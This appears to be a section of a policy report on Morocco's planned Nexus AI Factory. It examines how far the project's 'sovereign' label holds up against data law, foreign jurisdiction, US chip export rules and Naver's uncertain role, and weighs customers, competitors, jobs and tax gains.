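Nearly every description of the Nexus AI Factory calls it sovereign, a word that covers several kinds of control. Morocco would firmly control where the data is stored, but it would have much less say over the companies, software and chips that process it.

Bouzaroita describes the project as a "sovereign, integrated infrastructure" for both domestic demand and international operations, but does not define "sovereign". The industry uses the word loosely. NVIDIA applies it to AI factories that telecoms companies run on its chips, including Indosat's in Indonesia and Singtel's in Singapore. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $1 billion in Naver to boost Korean AI infrastucture* (2026) refers to "Korea's sovereign AI factory infrastructure", although most of the money for that expansion is to come from abroad.

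The table separates five kinds of control and applies each to the Moroccan plan.

| Kind of control | The Nexus plan | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | In Morocco | Where backups and logs go |
| Whose law reaches it | Moroccan law at the site; British and possibly Korean or US law through the companies | Which company will sign customer contracts |
| Who owns and runs the site | Nexus, based in London, with Naver as platform operator in the 2025 plan | Who will own the Moroccan company; whether Naver is still the operator |
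| Whose software and models run on it | Naver's, in the 2025 plan | The current choice |
| Who can cut off chips and updates | Nvidia and the US government | The terms of any supply and support contract |

Morocco's position is weakest on ownership. The reported April terms give the state no shares, no board seat and no right to take over the site if Nexus fails. The government could still inspect the building, enforce court orders there or refuse permits, because the site is in Morocco. But if it seized the data center, it would also need people who could run it. Morocco has some experienced operators of ordinary data centers, including Maroc Telecom, Inwi, Medasys and N+ONE, which hold more than 84% of the existing market, according to allAfrica. None of these four companies has an announced role in running the Nexus site.

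### What Naver promised, and whether it is still involved

Naver made the strongest promise of sovereignty, writing in June 2025 that everything from storage to processing and operations would happen "locally and independently". It said its cloud subsidiary would be "a key platform operator", alongside Nexus and Lloyds Capital.

Storing and processing data locally only requires disks and GPUs in Morocco, but operating the system locally is harder. Many cloud companies keep a customer's data in one country while engineers in another manage the system, and the software that controls user accounts and updates may depend on servers at headquarters. If Naver meant its promise of local operation literally, staff in Morocco could keep the platform running even if the connection to Korea were cut. Naver did not explain how it would arrange this or how many people it would station in Morocco.

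According to Nexus's release in Startup Recipe, the platform would combine Naver's cloud system with CLOVA, Naver's set of AI models and tools. It would use "zero-trust" security, which checks every request, even one from inside the network. Customers could restrict where their data goes through "in-region data residency controls". The release doesn't define the region, but it discusses Europe, the Middle East and Africa as one market, so "in-region" could include countries other than Morocco.

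Maroc Telecom was to sell the service under its own brand to Moroccan businesses and public bodies. Customers would deal with a familiar local company, but Naver would still control the code. Maroc Telecom also has a foreign majority owner, the Emirati group e&, which holds 53%. The Moroccan state holds 22%.

It is uncertain whether Naver still has this role, because the April 2026 reports conflict on its part in the project. Middle East AI News still described Naver as the platform's operator, but its passage on sovereignty closely follows Naver's 2025 release, including the figure of 15 km from Europe, so it is weak evidence of a new commitment. In October, The North Africa Post covered the appointment of the construction firm FiveNines without mentioning Naver.

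Naver has since made new plans. In June 2026 it agreed to build AI factories with Nvidia, as 한 (2026) reported in *[AI 고속도로] 네이버-엔비디아, 초대형 AI 인프라 '동맹'…유럽·중동 소버린 공략한다*. Naver would find sites and run them, Nvidia would supply GPUs and look for customers, and the two would share the risks and rewards. They want to sell sovereign AI in Europe and the Middle East, which is very close to the Moroccan pitch, but they start from Naver's site in Sejong, and the article does not mention Morocco. Morocco is also absent from a November interview with Kim Byeong-jun, a Naver Cloud director, published by 한 (2026) as *[AI 리더스] 네이버클라우드 "아시아 대표 AI 팩토리 기업 도약…글로벌 공략 박차"*.

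No one has announced that Naver is leaving. It probably remains a possible operator without a binding commitment, and Morocco has probably become a lower priority for it. Naver plans to open 55 MW of capacity in Korea in the first half of 2027, and to reach 100 MW by the end of that year and 200 MW in 2028. Nexus would need Naver's engineers during the same period.

Kim also said that the largest single cluster Naver has run had about 4,000 GPUs. Nouaceur could hold 5,000 to 8,000, so it would be a step up in scale for Naver too, though the Korean expansion should give it practice first. Kim described a hybrid design for overseas customers worried about sovereignty, which keeps security-critical work in the customer's own data center and sends the rest to a private AI factory. A Moroccan ministry that followed this advice would keep its most sensitive work in its own data center rather than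 at Nouaceur.

If Naver drops out, Nexus could build a platform from open-source software or buy one from another supplier. It would then need new support for its sovereignty claim, because all the published promises about local operation come from Naver's plan.

### Moroccan rules on personal and sensitive data

Morocco's 2009 data protection law, Law 09-08, requires organizations to have a lawful reason for processing personal data and to notify the regulator, the CNDP. They need authorization to process sensitive data such as health records. They can send personal data abroad only if the destination protects it adequately or an exception applies.

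A data center in Nouaceur would help a Moroccan hospital or bank avoid many of these transfer problems, but not necessarily all of them. If an engineer in Korea could open the hospital's files while fixing a fault, the data would in effect have left the country, even though the disks had not moved. The hospital would need to know who has administrator access and from where.

Law 09-08 does not itself require organizations to keep personal data in Morocco. Law 05-20, a 2020 cybersecurity law, sets the stricter hosting rule for the sensitive data of public bodies and operators of vital infrastructure. Sensitivity depends on the harm a leak or failure would cause the organization or the state, so sensitive data can be about a power grid as well as about people. A 2024 decree lets these organizations use outside cloud companies for such data, but only those approved by the DGSSI, the national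 cybersecurity agency.

This gives Nexus an opening, since a cloud in Paris or Virginia cannot meet a rule that data stay in Morocco. Location is only the first requirement, though, and none of the coverage reports that Nexus or Naver has DGSSI approval or has applied for it. An application may be premature while the design is unfinished, but public bodies could not move sensitive systems to the site without approval.

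### Which foreign governments could demand data

Nexus says it wants to operate without exposure to US jurisdiction, which might matter to customers mainly because of the US CLOUD Act. Under this 2018 law, American investigators with a valid warrant or order can require any provider subject to US jurisdiction, including a foreign one, to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

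European concern about the law is well founded. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a senior legal executive at Microsoft France, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never be handed to US authorities without French consent. Keeping the data in France did not remove the risk, because Microsoft is an American company.

Nvidia is the only company linked to Nexus that is clearly under US jurisdiction. That matters little if Nvidia only sells the chips, because a chipmaker doesn't hold its customers' data. It would matter more if Nvidia ran part of the service, gave remote support with access to customer files, or received detailed logs. The June partnership with Naver suggests a closer role because, according to 한, it includes DSX, an Nvidia platform that manages an AI factory's design, power, networks and software operation together. If Nexus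 adopted the same platform, it would have to check what information leaves the site.

Naver is Korean but does substantial business in the United States. It bought the California clothing marketplace Poshmark in 2023, and its comics company, Webtoon Entertainment, is listed in New York. A US court might therefore have jurisdiction over part of the group, but investigators would have to show that this part controlled the data in Morocco. That would be hard if a separate company ran the platform there and held the access rights. Nvidia's small planned stake in Naver would not give Nvidia control of the data.

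Nexus itself has no known US business, and buying American chips does not put it under the CLOUD Act. But it is based in London, and Britain's Investigatory Powers Act gives British authorities broad powers to demand data from communications and cloud companies. An agreement between Britain and the United States, in force since October 2022, also lets each country's investigators send orders in serious criminal cases directly to providers in the other. The agreement removes British legal obstacles to answering an American order. It does not by itself bring every British company under US jurisdiction, and US investigators cannot use it to target people in Britain.

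So Nexus can credibly offer less exposure to American law than a US cloud company, but not a complete escape from foreign law. Customers could reduce the remaining risk by encrypting stored files with keys that only they hold, which would leave Nexus with little readable data to hand over. This protection is weaker while a model is using the data, because the processor needs it in readable form. Recent Nvidia chips can shield data from the operator during this step through a technique called confidential computing, but Nexus has not said whether it will offer it.

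### European personal data in Morocco

Some commentary suggests that a European company can meet its privacy obligations just by hosting its data in Morocco. In allAfrica, the analyst Thierry Berthier writes that Morocco amended Law 09-08 in 2023 to bring it closer to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and that this allowed French, Spanish and Belgian firms to host data there lawfully. Judging by its title, the page he links to for the amendment is the Moroccan regulator's discussion of "convergence" between the two laws.

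Even a thorough reform would not have had the effect Berthier describes. The GDPR allows personal data to flow freely to a country outside the European Economic Area only if the European Commission has found that the country protects such data adequately. The Commission has adopted these adequacy decisions for fewer than twenty countries and territories, including South Korea and the United Kingdom but not Morocco. A French company would therefore face fewer legal steps in sending its customer records to Naver in Sejong or to a data center in London than in sending them to Nouaceur.

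European companies can still lawfully send personal data to Morocco. French firms have run call centers there for years, and these handle a great deal of it. Companies usually rely on standard contractual clauses, written by the European Commission, in which the recipient promises to protect the data to European standards. The European company must also have a data processing contract and tell people where their data goes.

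The clauses bind Nexus but not the Moroccan state. Since a 2020 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, known as Schrems II, companies have had to assess whether the destination's laws and surveillance practices would prevent the contract from protecting the data. Points in Morocco's favor include its data protection authority and its membership since 2019 of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. A 2021 report by a group of newspapers counts against it. They reported that a Moroccan client of the spyware maker NSO had selected French politicians' phone numbers as possible targets. Morocco denied using the spyware.

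If the assessment finds a serious risk, the company has to add safeguards or keep the data at home. Encryption is the usual safeguard, but European regulators wrote in their guidance that they could not find an effective technical fix for cases where a cloud provider needs readable data and the destination's authorities have excessive powers to demand it. That guidance predates confidential computing on GPUs, which might now provide a fix for some uses.

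Keeping data under Moroccan law suits a Moroccan ministry, but for a European company it triggers the GDPR's rules on data transfers. This is nearly the reverse of how Middle East AI News presents it, as "a critical requirement" for clients under the GDPR. Nexus could serve both groups by running separate services with different contracts and access rules, but calling the services "sovereign" would not automatically give either group a legal benefit.

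These rules apply only to personal data. A European engineering firm training a model on machine measurements, or a laboratory simulating new materials, would not need an adequacy decision. This kind of work would be easier for Nexus to start with.

### US export rules for the chips

All the Nvidia chips discussed for Nexus fall under US export controls, whoever owns the data center. The strictest version of these controls, the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, never took full effect. It would have extended license requirements to most of the world and limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The limit for countries such as Morocco would have been equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. A Vera Rubin GPU is several times as powerful as an H100, so the first two Nexus phases might have used up Morocco's allowance.

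The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and did not introduce an equivalent system at the time. Narrower rules from October 2023 stayed in force, while the administration negotiated the largest sales, such as those to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, country by country.

The 2023 rules require a license to send advanced AI chips to a list of countries that includes China, Russia and much of the Middle East. Egypt is on the list but Morocco is not, so Nvidia could normally ship to Nouaceur without an individual license. The rules also require a license for sales to buyers anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Nothing known about Nexus's owners would trigger this requirement, and neither would Lloyds Capital's base in Dubai. Chips sent to a Dubai warehouse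 first would need a license, however, because the Emirates are on the list.

Neither Nexus nor Nvidia has announced a US license for the project, which is not a warning sign if none is required. The US ambassador's enthusiasm suggests that Washington would like the sale to go ahead. But the sale will depend on the rules in force on the day of shipment, probably in 2027 or later, and the United States has changed its chip controls several times since 2022.

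American rules still apply to the chips after delivery, so Nexus could not freely move them to a restricted country. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department also warned cloud companies that they may need a license if they know a customer will use the chips to train models for Chinese military or weapons purposes. Nexus would therefore have to screen its customers under American rules, even when the customer, the data and the machines were all outside the United States.

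A later ban on exports to Morocco would not stop machines that were already running. Nvidia wrote in 2025 that its chips contain no "kill switch". But the site would gradually deteriorate without spare parts and updates. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs in 2024, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a site the size of Nouaceur would have roughly 450 to 730 such faults a year. Engineers can clear some of them with a restart, but others need new hardware. Without security updates, the site would also become riskier for customers within months.

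Software services can stop much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India had not sanctioned Nayara. The refiner lost access to its email and files, and Microsoft restored the service only after Nayara went to court. A Moroccan customer could lose access in the same way if its platform depended on accounts or licenses that a foreign supplier could suspend.

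### Whether partial control is worth having

Supporters can accept all of this and still defend the project, since no country makes everything in an AI data center. They can argue that Morocco would gain more from foreign-made machines on its own soil than from ones elsewhere, because its courts could exercise jurisdiction over the site and its engineers could learn to run it.

Bae Seong-jun, a Naver Cloud executive, made a version of this argument at a forum in Seoul in October 2026, reported by 최 (2026) in *"컴퓨팅 주권은 소유 아닌 의사결정권"⋯네이버클라우드, 'AI 운영 주권' 개념 제시*. Bae divided AI infrastructure into four layers: chips and power, data centers, the cloud, and models with the services built on them. He said practically no country can supply every layer with its own technology and capital. He defined sovereign AI as the ability to build, operate and change the whole system according to decisions made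 at home. A country can meet that definition while using foreign GPUs, as long as it decides where the data goes, which security rules apply, and who can change the service's prices and features.

Bae treated the cloud layer as central. A country with land, power and money can build a data center and buy chips. It can also choose among foreign models, which have become easier to replace as more developers release theirs for anyone to run. But sharing machines safely among many customers and dealing with faults and attacks every day takes years of experience, which a country can't quickly buy. Bae's employer sells this service, and he was asking the Korean government to buy more of it, but his reasoning is still sound and fits the Moroccan case well.

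The Nexus plan would do poorly by Bae's test, however. If Naver runs the platform, a Korean company will control the layer he considers decisive, and Nexus, in London, will set the commercial terms. Morocco would control the location and some of the security rules, but not prices, features or whether the service continues. Bae also warned that computing capacity alone does not bring sovereignty. A state that relies on a young GPU rental company takes on the risks of that company's debts and its dependence on a few customers. This warning applies to Nexus, which was founded in 2025 and has not yet announced any financing.

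*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, distinguishes control over the territory where the computing happens, the company that provides it and the maker of the chips. Morocco would have the first, while the provider would be British and the chips American. The Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which the European Commission published in October 2025 for its own purchasing, grades cloud services from 0 to 4 on several criteria, including legal jurisdiction, operations and supply chain. These grades are more useful here than a single label because they let a buyer accept foreign chips and still insist on local administrators.

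The supporters' argument also depends on the alternatives. Morocco already has local hosting, and American cloud companies are adding more. allAfrica reports that Oracle is expanding in Casablanca, that Orange Maroc works with Amazon's cloud business, and that Maroc Telecom has signed an agreement with Google Cloud worth about $3 billion. A platform run by Nexus and Naver would leave Moroccan customers less exposed to US law than these services do, and would give them a second source of computing if an American company cut them off. Both benefits would still depend on Nvidia or another American chip designer. Given its agreement with Google, Maroc Telecom also might not put much effort into selling the Nexus service.

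Cassava Technologies also plans a site in Morocco, so the country may be able to choose between two non-American operators. But Cassava's African ownership would not give Morocco more legal control than British ownership does, and both companies would depend on Nvidia.

Partial control is therefore useful to Morocco, mainly for public bodies that must keep data in the country and need more computing than local operators now provide. Its value will depend on contracts that Nexus and the state have yet to announce. The state could ask for a reserved share of the GPUs, Moroccan administrators with full access, encryption keys held by the customer, and a stock of spare parts. The most valuable term would be a right to take over operations if Nexus or Naver pulled out, with the software and manuals needed to do so. Morocco will have the most leverage before it grants permits and any public money.

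## Who would use it, and what Morocco would gain

Nexus has not announced any customers for its Moroccan data centers. It hopes to rent computing power mainly to European companies and governments, and to Moroccan ministries and businesses. Morocco's gains depend largely on whether those customers come, because the sites themselves will employ few people.

### European, Moroccan and African customers

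BMI, a Fitch Solutions research firm, concluded in June 2026 that the consortium chose the Casablanca area mainly because it is close to Europe, not because of demand in Morocco. Le360's *Morocco’s data center capacity set to surge* (2026), which summarizes BMI's findings, adds that much of the large-scale capacity planned in Morocco is for European work that can tolerate a delay. This includes training models and jobs such as running a model over millions of documents overnight.

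Some European customers need to look abroad. The research firm DC Byte, cited in Malinga (2026), *Land availability gives SA edge in data centre race*, found that shortages of power and land in the main European hubs were pushing developers and customers elsewhere. DC Byte counts 93 gigawatts of capacity, built or planned, across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Nexus's first 36 MW would be 0.04% of that, so a handful of European customers could fill both sites.

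Those customers have other choices, though. In July 2025 Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced a 230 MW AI site at Narvik, in northern Norway, where hydropower is cheap and available day and night. Norway also applies the GDPR, so a German company could send personal data there without the extra steps the GDPR requires for transfers to Morocco. Nexus would have to beat such sites on price or delivery date, and it has published neither a price nor a firm date.

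Sensitive public data must stay in Morocco, which gives some Moroccan customers a reason to buy locally. BMI expects the state's move to online services to be a major source of demand. Banks should provide steady business too. But *Africa Data Centre Market 2026* (2026) puts the time needed to sign up an African business at six months to several years, partly because many banks, telecoms companies and public agencies still run their own servers. To have Moroccan customers when it opens, Nexus should already be negotiating with them.

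The published plans give the least attention to users elsewhere in Africa. A company in Dakar could benefit, since Casablanca is about 2,300 km away and a signal needs at least 23 milliseconds for the round trip. Aimuengheuwa (2026), in *Africa Holds Just 0.6% Global Data Centre Capacity*, reports that African users usually wait more than 70 to 100 milliseconds for a reply from the big cloud regions abroad. But Nexus has not set aside any capacity for African customers or offered them a lower price.

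### Maroc Telecom's role

Maroc Telecom was to resell the Nexus service under its own brand. The June 2025 release in Startup Recipe named it as both a backer and the "go-to-market partner" for Morocco. Maroc Telecom already sells phone lines and internet access to thousands of Moroccan businesses. A new company with an office in London would need years to build a similar sales network.

It is doubtful that the arrangement still stands, though neither partner has announced a break. Developing Telecoms and Middle East AI News did not mention Maroc Telecom in their reports on the April 2026 memorandum, and neither did The North Africa Post in October. The 2025 release doesn't describe a sales contract with a minimum purchase, so Maroc Telecom may never have been obliged to sell anything.

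The $3 billion agreement with Google Cloud, which could distract Maroc Telecom from selling for Nexus, may not have been signed. Thierry Berthier wrote in allAfrica that it had been, but the Africa Intelligence article he cites, published a month after Nexus's release, describes the alliance only as "en vue", or in prospect.

Without Maroc Telecom, Nexus could hire its own staff or find another reseller, such as the telecoms company Inwi. It could also ignore the domestic market at first and rent a whole site to one foreign customer. That would satisfy lenders most quickly but leave Moroccan users with little.

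### Moroccan demand for cloud computing

BMI forecasts that Moroccan spending on cloud services will grow by more than a fifth each year, from $981 million in 2026 to nearly $2.7 billion in 2031. Nexus could not compete for most of this money, because cloud spending also includes email, accounting software and ordinary storage.

Naver's 20 MW order in South Korea, at $15 million to $19 million per megawatt a year, gives a rough idea of the revenue Nexus would seek. At those prices, the 16 MW at Nouaceur would bring in $240 million to $300 million a year, around a tenth of forecast Moroccan cloud spending in 2031. Filling both sites would take a fifth to a quarter of that spending, and filling a 500 MW complex would take at least $7.5 billion a year, almost three times the total. Moroccan customers could therefore fill part of Nouaceur by the early 2030s, but the later phases make sense only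 if foreign customers rent nearly all of the capacity.

Cost may hold back smaller businesses. Ziyan (2026), in *Cloud et intelligence artificielle*, warns that Morocco's small and medium-sized firms will probably be the first to suffer from rising cloud and AI bills. A local data center would not necessarily lower those bills, because Nexus would pay world prices for its chips and would have no reason to charge Moroccan firms less than Spanish firms for the same machines.

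### Where the 40% figure comes from

Berthier bases his warning about empty data centers on an average utilization rate of about 40% across Africa. He links the figure to the 2026 economic report of the Africa Data Centres Association, a trade body, but press accounts of that report give other figures. *Africa’s Data Centre Capacity Lags Global Growth Despite Surge in Investment* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports that about a third of built capacity outside South Africa is live or fully fitted out, compared with roughly 74% in South Africa.

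These two numbers average 40% only if South Africa has about a sixth of the continent's capacity, and it has far more. If its share were half, the average would be 54%. Berthier's figure may be a simple average across countries, not weighted by size. In any case, it is too low for the share of Africa's total capacity in use.

The figure is also a poor guide to a GPU site. Many African data centers rent out space and power to tenants who bring their own servers. The operator of such a building can leave a hall empty for years at little cost, and Wolfenden reports that many operators deliberately build ahead of demand, planning over 10 to 20 years. Aimuengheuwa writes that a new African data center may need up to eight years to reach 85% occupancy.

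Nexus couldn't wait that long, because it would own or lease the chips itself. About two thirds of its budget, or $860 million, would probably go to computing equipment. If that equipment lasts five years, it loses about $170 million in value each year. At 40% use, Nexus would waste around $100 million a year on idle machines. It would also have to replace all the equipment within eight years.

On the other hand, demand for GPUs is much stronger than demand for ordinary server space. *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that AI was taking up new capacity around the world as soon as it was built. Cassava's African AI factories were also filling faster than expected that month. Nexus would probably find customers if it opened now, but it is more likely to open in 2028, when it will compete with the large sites now under construction in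 Europe and the Gulf.

### Other data centers planned in Morocco

Developers had announced close to 2,000 MW of data centers in Morocco by January 2026, according to allAfrica's *Morocco Attracts Data Center Investments Despite Power, Demand Gaps* (2026). In *Building data centers for Africa's unique market dynamics*, McKinsey expects the continent to need 1,500 to 2,200 MW by 2030, so Morocco's plans alone could meet nearly all African demand. Most of this capacity will not exist by then, and the allAfrica article quotes analysts who expect developers to delay or shrink several of the largest projects.

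Estimates of Morocco's current capacity are unreliable. BMI counts 14 data centers with 1.5 MW in operation, but Le360's summary also describes a single Orange Morocco facility of 1.5 MW, so the total must be higher. DC Byte lists 66 MW in 17 facilities, including unbuilt ones. BMI counts another 140 MW under construction and 400 MW planned. Middle East AI News puts Morocco's share of African capacity at a doubtful 35%, which may come from the 140 MW under construction, since that is exactly 35% of the 400 MW the outlet expected for the continent.

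Some of BMI's information on Nexus was also out of date. BMI still described a 40 MW first phase with Blackwell chips and said the project had regulatory approvals, although Daoudi reported in October that FiveNines was still preparing to apply for permits. BMI did expect construction to run through 2027 and 2028, which is more realistic than the official timetable.

| Project | Size | Sponsor | Status | Overlap with Nexus |
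|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dakhla | 500 MW | Energy and digital ministries | Ministries approved the plan in January 2026 | Government and African customers |
| Sovereign data center | 50 MW | Digital ministry, with Vertiv | Memorandum signed in July 2026; studies to follow | Government customers |
| Cassava's AI factory | Not given | Cassava Technologies, with Nvidia | Planned, with no site or date | Nearly all customers |
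| Tetouan | 386 MW | Iozera, a Texas company | Announced in 2024; due in the second half of 2026 | Foreign AI customers |
| OneCloud's GPU service | Not given | OneCloud, a Moroccan cloud company | On sale | Moroccan businesses |
| Mohammed VI Polytechnic University | Not given | State-backed | Operating | Little; ordinary hosting |

Cassava is the most direct competitor, since it already rents out Nvidia GPUs elsewhere in Africa. It could start small in Morocco by putting chips in someone else's building, which would be much faster than construction on bare land. Amine Benchekroun of the equipment maker Schneider Electric told allAfrica that "the first company to deliver will win the market". He probably overstates the advantage with customers who can rent from several suppliers, but an early operator would have a good chance of signing the ministries and banks, which rarely change providers.

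Iozera's project looks weaker than its size suggests. The company plans to spend $500 million on 386 MW, or $1.3 million per megawatt. An ordinary data center costs about ten times as much per megawatt, even without computers, so $500 million could pay for the first part of the site at most. The project would be in Tetouan, in northern Morocco, so it might compete with Nexus's second site for grid capacity.

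Nexus could lose its government customers if Morocco builds a sovereign data center with Vertiv, an American maker of power and cooling equipment. The digital ministry signed a memorandum with Nexus in April and another with Vertiv in July. The second could lead to a 50 MW site, larger than both Nexus phases combined, but *Le Maroc s’allie à Vertiv pour un data center souverain* (Kerboute, 2026) describes the site as a prospect rather than a commitment. According to *الرباط*, a notice on the government website Maroc.ma, the ministry and Vertiv agreed to share expertise, prepare technical studies and explore new designs. A ministry with its own data center would have less need to rent space from Nexus, a British company, although it might still rent GPUs.

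Moroccan firms can already rent GPUs within the country from OneCloud. OneCloud's *Next-Generation on-demand GPU Power Delivered From Morocco’s Sovereign Cloud* advertises uses such as document scanning and chatbots in Darija, or Moroccan Arabic. A small cluster is enough for most such work. Nexus would matter more to a Moroccan company that wanted to train a sizeable model of its own.

### The site at Dakhla

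The government's 500 MW project is at Dakhla, in the disputed territory of Western Sahara. Morocco controls most of the territory and claims all of it, while the Algerian-backed Polisario Front seeks independence. The United Nations lists Western Sahara as non-self-governing, meaning its people have not yet decided its future. The United States recognized Moroccan sovereignty over the territory in 2020, and in October 2025 the UN Security Council backed negotiations based on Morocco's autonomy plan.

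The dispute creates risks for investors at Dakhla that they would not face at Nouaceur. In October 2024 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's approval of two trade agreements with Morocco because the people of Western Sahara had not consented to their application there. The ruling did not concern data centers, but a European bank or customer would want legal advice before signing a long contract at Dakhla. Some investors avoid the territory altogether. Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded Cairn Energy and Kosmos Energy in 2016 because they were exploring for oil off the coast of Western Sahara. American investors may worry less, given their government's position on the dispute.

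Digital minister Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni presents Dakhla as part of a network that would make Morocco a "regional digital hub serving Africa", according to Tech Labari's *Morocco to Build 500MW Renewable-Powered Data Centre*. Dakhla would therefore compete with Nexus mainly for government and African customers, while Nexus is aimed at Europe. They could also compete for wind turbines, engineers and state support. If Nexus bought wind power from the far south for its later phases, it would take on part of the legal risk.

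### Jobs, and a study from Virginia

Nexus is forecast to create 125 direct jobs, or one for about every $10 million invested. Renault's car plant near Tangier, which opened in 2012, cost a similar amount and was expected to create about 6,000 direct jobs, nearly fifty times as many. *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa*, an opinion article from the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research institute, argues that data centers in general create few permanent jobs and need new servers every few years.

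Some of the best evidence on the local effects of data centers comes from Virginia, which has more of them than anywhere else in the world. The state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, interviewed companies and local officials for *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), and used an economic model to trace the industry's spending through suppliers and workers' wages. It estimated that data centers supported 74,000 jobs, $5.5 billion in pay and $9.1 billion of economic output in the state each year.

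Most of that benefit came from construction. JLARC found that a typical large data center building employed about 50 people once open, half of them contractors, but as many as 1,500 at the height of construction. Nexus's forecast of 50 jobs at Nouaceur fits this pattern well. FiveNines had 560 workers on its 9.6 MW European site at its peak, so construction at Nouaceur might employ several hundred people, perhaps a thousand, for a year or two.

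Virginia's total would not apply to Morocco, even scaled down. Virginia has hundreds of data centers, and builders move from one to the next, so the construction jobs there are effectively permanent. Two small Moroccan sites would provide a single short period of construction work. Morocco would also import more of what the project needs, including the chips and much of the specialized engineering. FiveNines chief executive Gerry Curran said Moroccan architects, engineers and technical advisers would work on the project, but their share of the contracts is not public.

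### The backers' reply

Supporters say the main gain is indirect, so direct jobs are the wrong measure. Nexus chief executive Jaap Zuiderveld said in April that the company was "creating an integrated ecosystem", not just installing machines. In 2025, Christopher Yoshida predicted "valuable spillover effects" from training, new partnerships and a stronger AI industry.

If cheap access to GPUs helped a Moroccan software company win customers in France, that company might hire more people than the data center itself. But companies can easily rent computing from abroad, so a local site would create new businesses only if it offered something a server in Paris does not, such as a lower price, reserved capacity or permission to hold sensitive data.

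The training center and the innovation hub are the parts of the project meant to produce these gains, but they are also the vaguest. They have no budget of their own, no published number of students or startups, and no partner university. The US International Trade Administration's *Morocco Country Commercial Guide* describes a shortage of people trained in cybersecurity, data science and software, and reports that Morocco has committed to training 100,000 people in digital skills by 2030. A center that trained 500 people a year from 2028 through 2030 would contribute 1.5% of that total. That small share could be more valuable if the graduates learned to run large GPU clusters, a rare skill in Morocco.

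Universities could gain the most from access to the machines. Mohammed VI Polytechnic University has had one of Africa's most powerful supercomputers, Toubkal, since 2021, but it mainly uses ordinary processors, which are much slower than GPUs for training AI models. If the state obtained 5% of Nexus's first two phases for researchers, the researchers would have 500 to 600 modern GPUs. At the price Naver is getting in Korea, that share would cost Nexus $27 million to $34 million a year in lost revenue. The company is unlikely to give up that much without something in return, such as a grant or quick permits.

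### Tax and trade

Morocco would earn corporate tax only on the profit that Nexus reports there. Large companies normally pay 35%, but those that agree with the state to invest at least 1.5 billion dirhams over five years pay 20%. Either phase could qualify Nexus for the lower rate, at which Morocco would collect $20 million on each $100 million of taxable profit. Profits may be small at first, because the company can deduct the falling value of its chips and the interest on its loans. If Morocco paid the largest possible investment grant, about $380 million, Nexus would have to earn $1.9 billion in taxable profit before the state recovered its money through this tax.

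JLARC found that data centers provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in five Virginia localities with established data center industries. Much of the money came from a yearly tax on the value of computer equipment. Morocco's investment agreements tend to reduce such charges, so Nouaceur is unlikely to get a similar windfall unless the state negotiates for one.

The project would at first worsen Morocco's trade balance, because nearly all of the roughly $860 million of computing equipment would be imported. Sales to European customers would then count as exports. If both sites were full and earned what Naver earns in Korea, they would bring in at least $540 million a year, more than enough to buy new chips every five years. Part of that income would leave the country as interest and as profits for foreign owners.

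### How much the project would add to the Digital 2030 targets

The official targets for 2030 are far larger than what the first two phases could deliver. Middle East AI News gives a jobs target of 270,000 for Digital 2030, while Le360 gives 240,000 for that strategy and the newer AI roadmap together. The table uses the lower number and optimistically assumes that both sites are full and charge Korean prices.

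| Target for 2030 | Possible contribution of the first two phases | Share of target |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 digital jobs | 125 direct jobs | 0.05% |
| 50,000 AI jobs | 125 direct jobs, if all count as AI jobs | 0.25% |
| Digital economy at 5% of output, about $9 billion today | About $450 million | 5% |
| Up to 40 billion dirhams from advanced digital services, mostly for foreign clients | About 5 billion dirhams | 13% |
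| 3,000 startups | No number published | Unknown |

So the project would add far more to output and exports than to jobs. But the output figure overstates Morocco's gain, because gross domestic product includes everything a company earns in a country, even if the profit goes to shareholders in London or Dubai. Most of the $450 million would go to lenders, owners and foreign chip suppliers. Moroccans would keep the wages, the taxes and whatever Nexus paid local suppliers, including TAQA Morocco, whose electricity sales to the two sites might come to $30 million a year.
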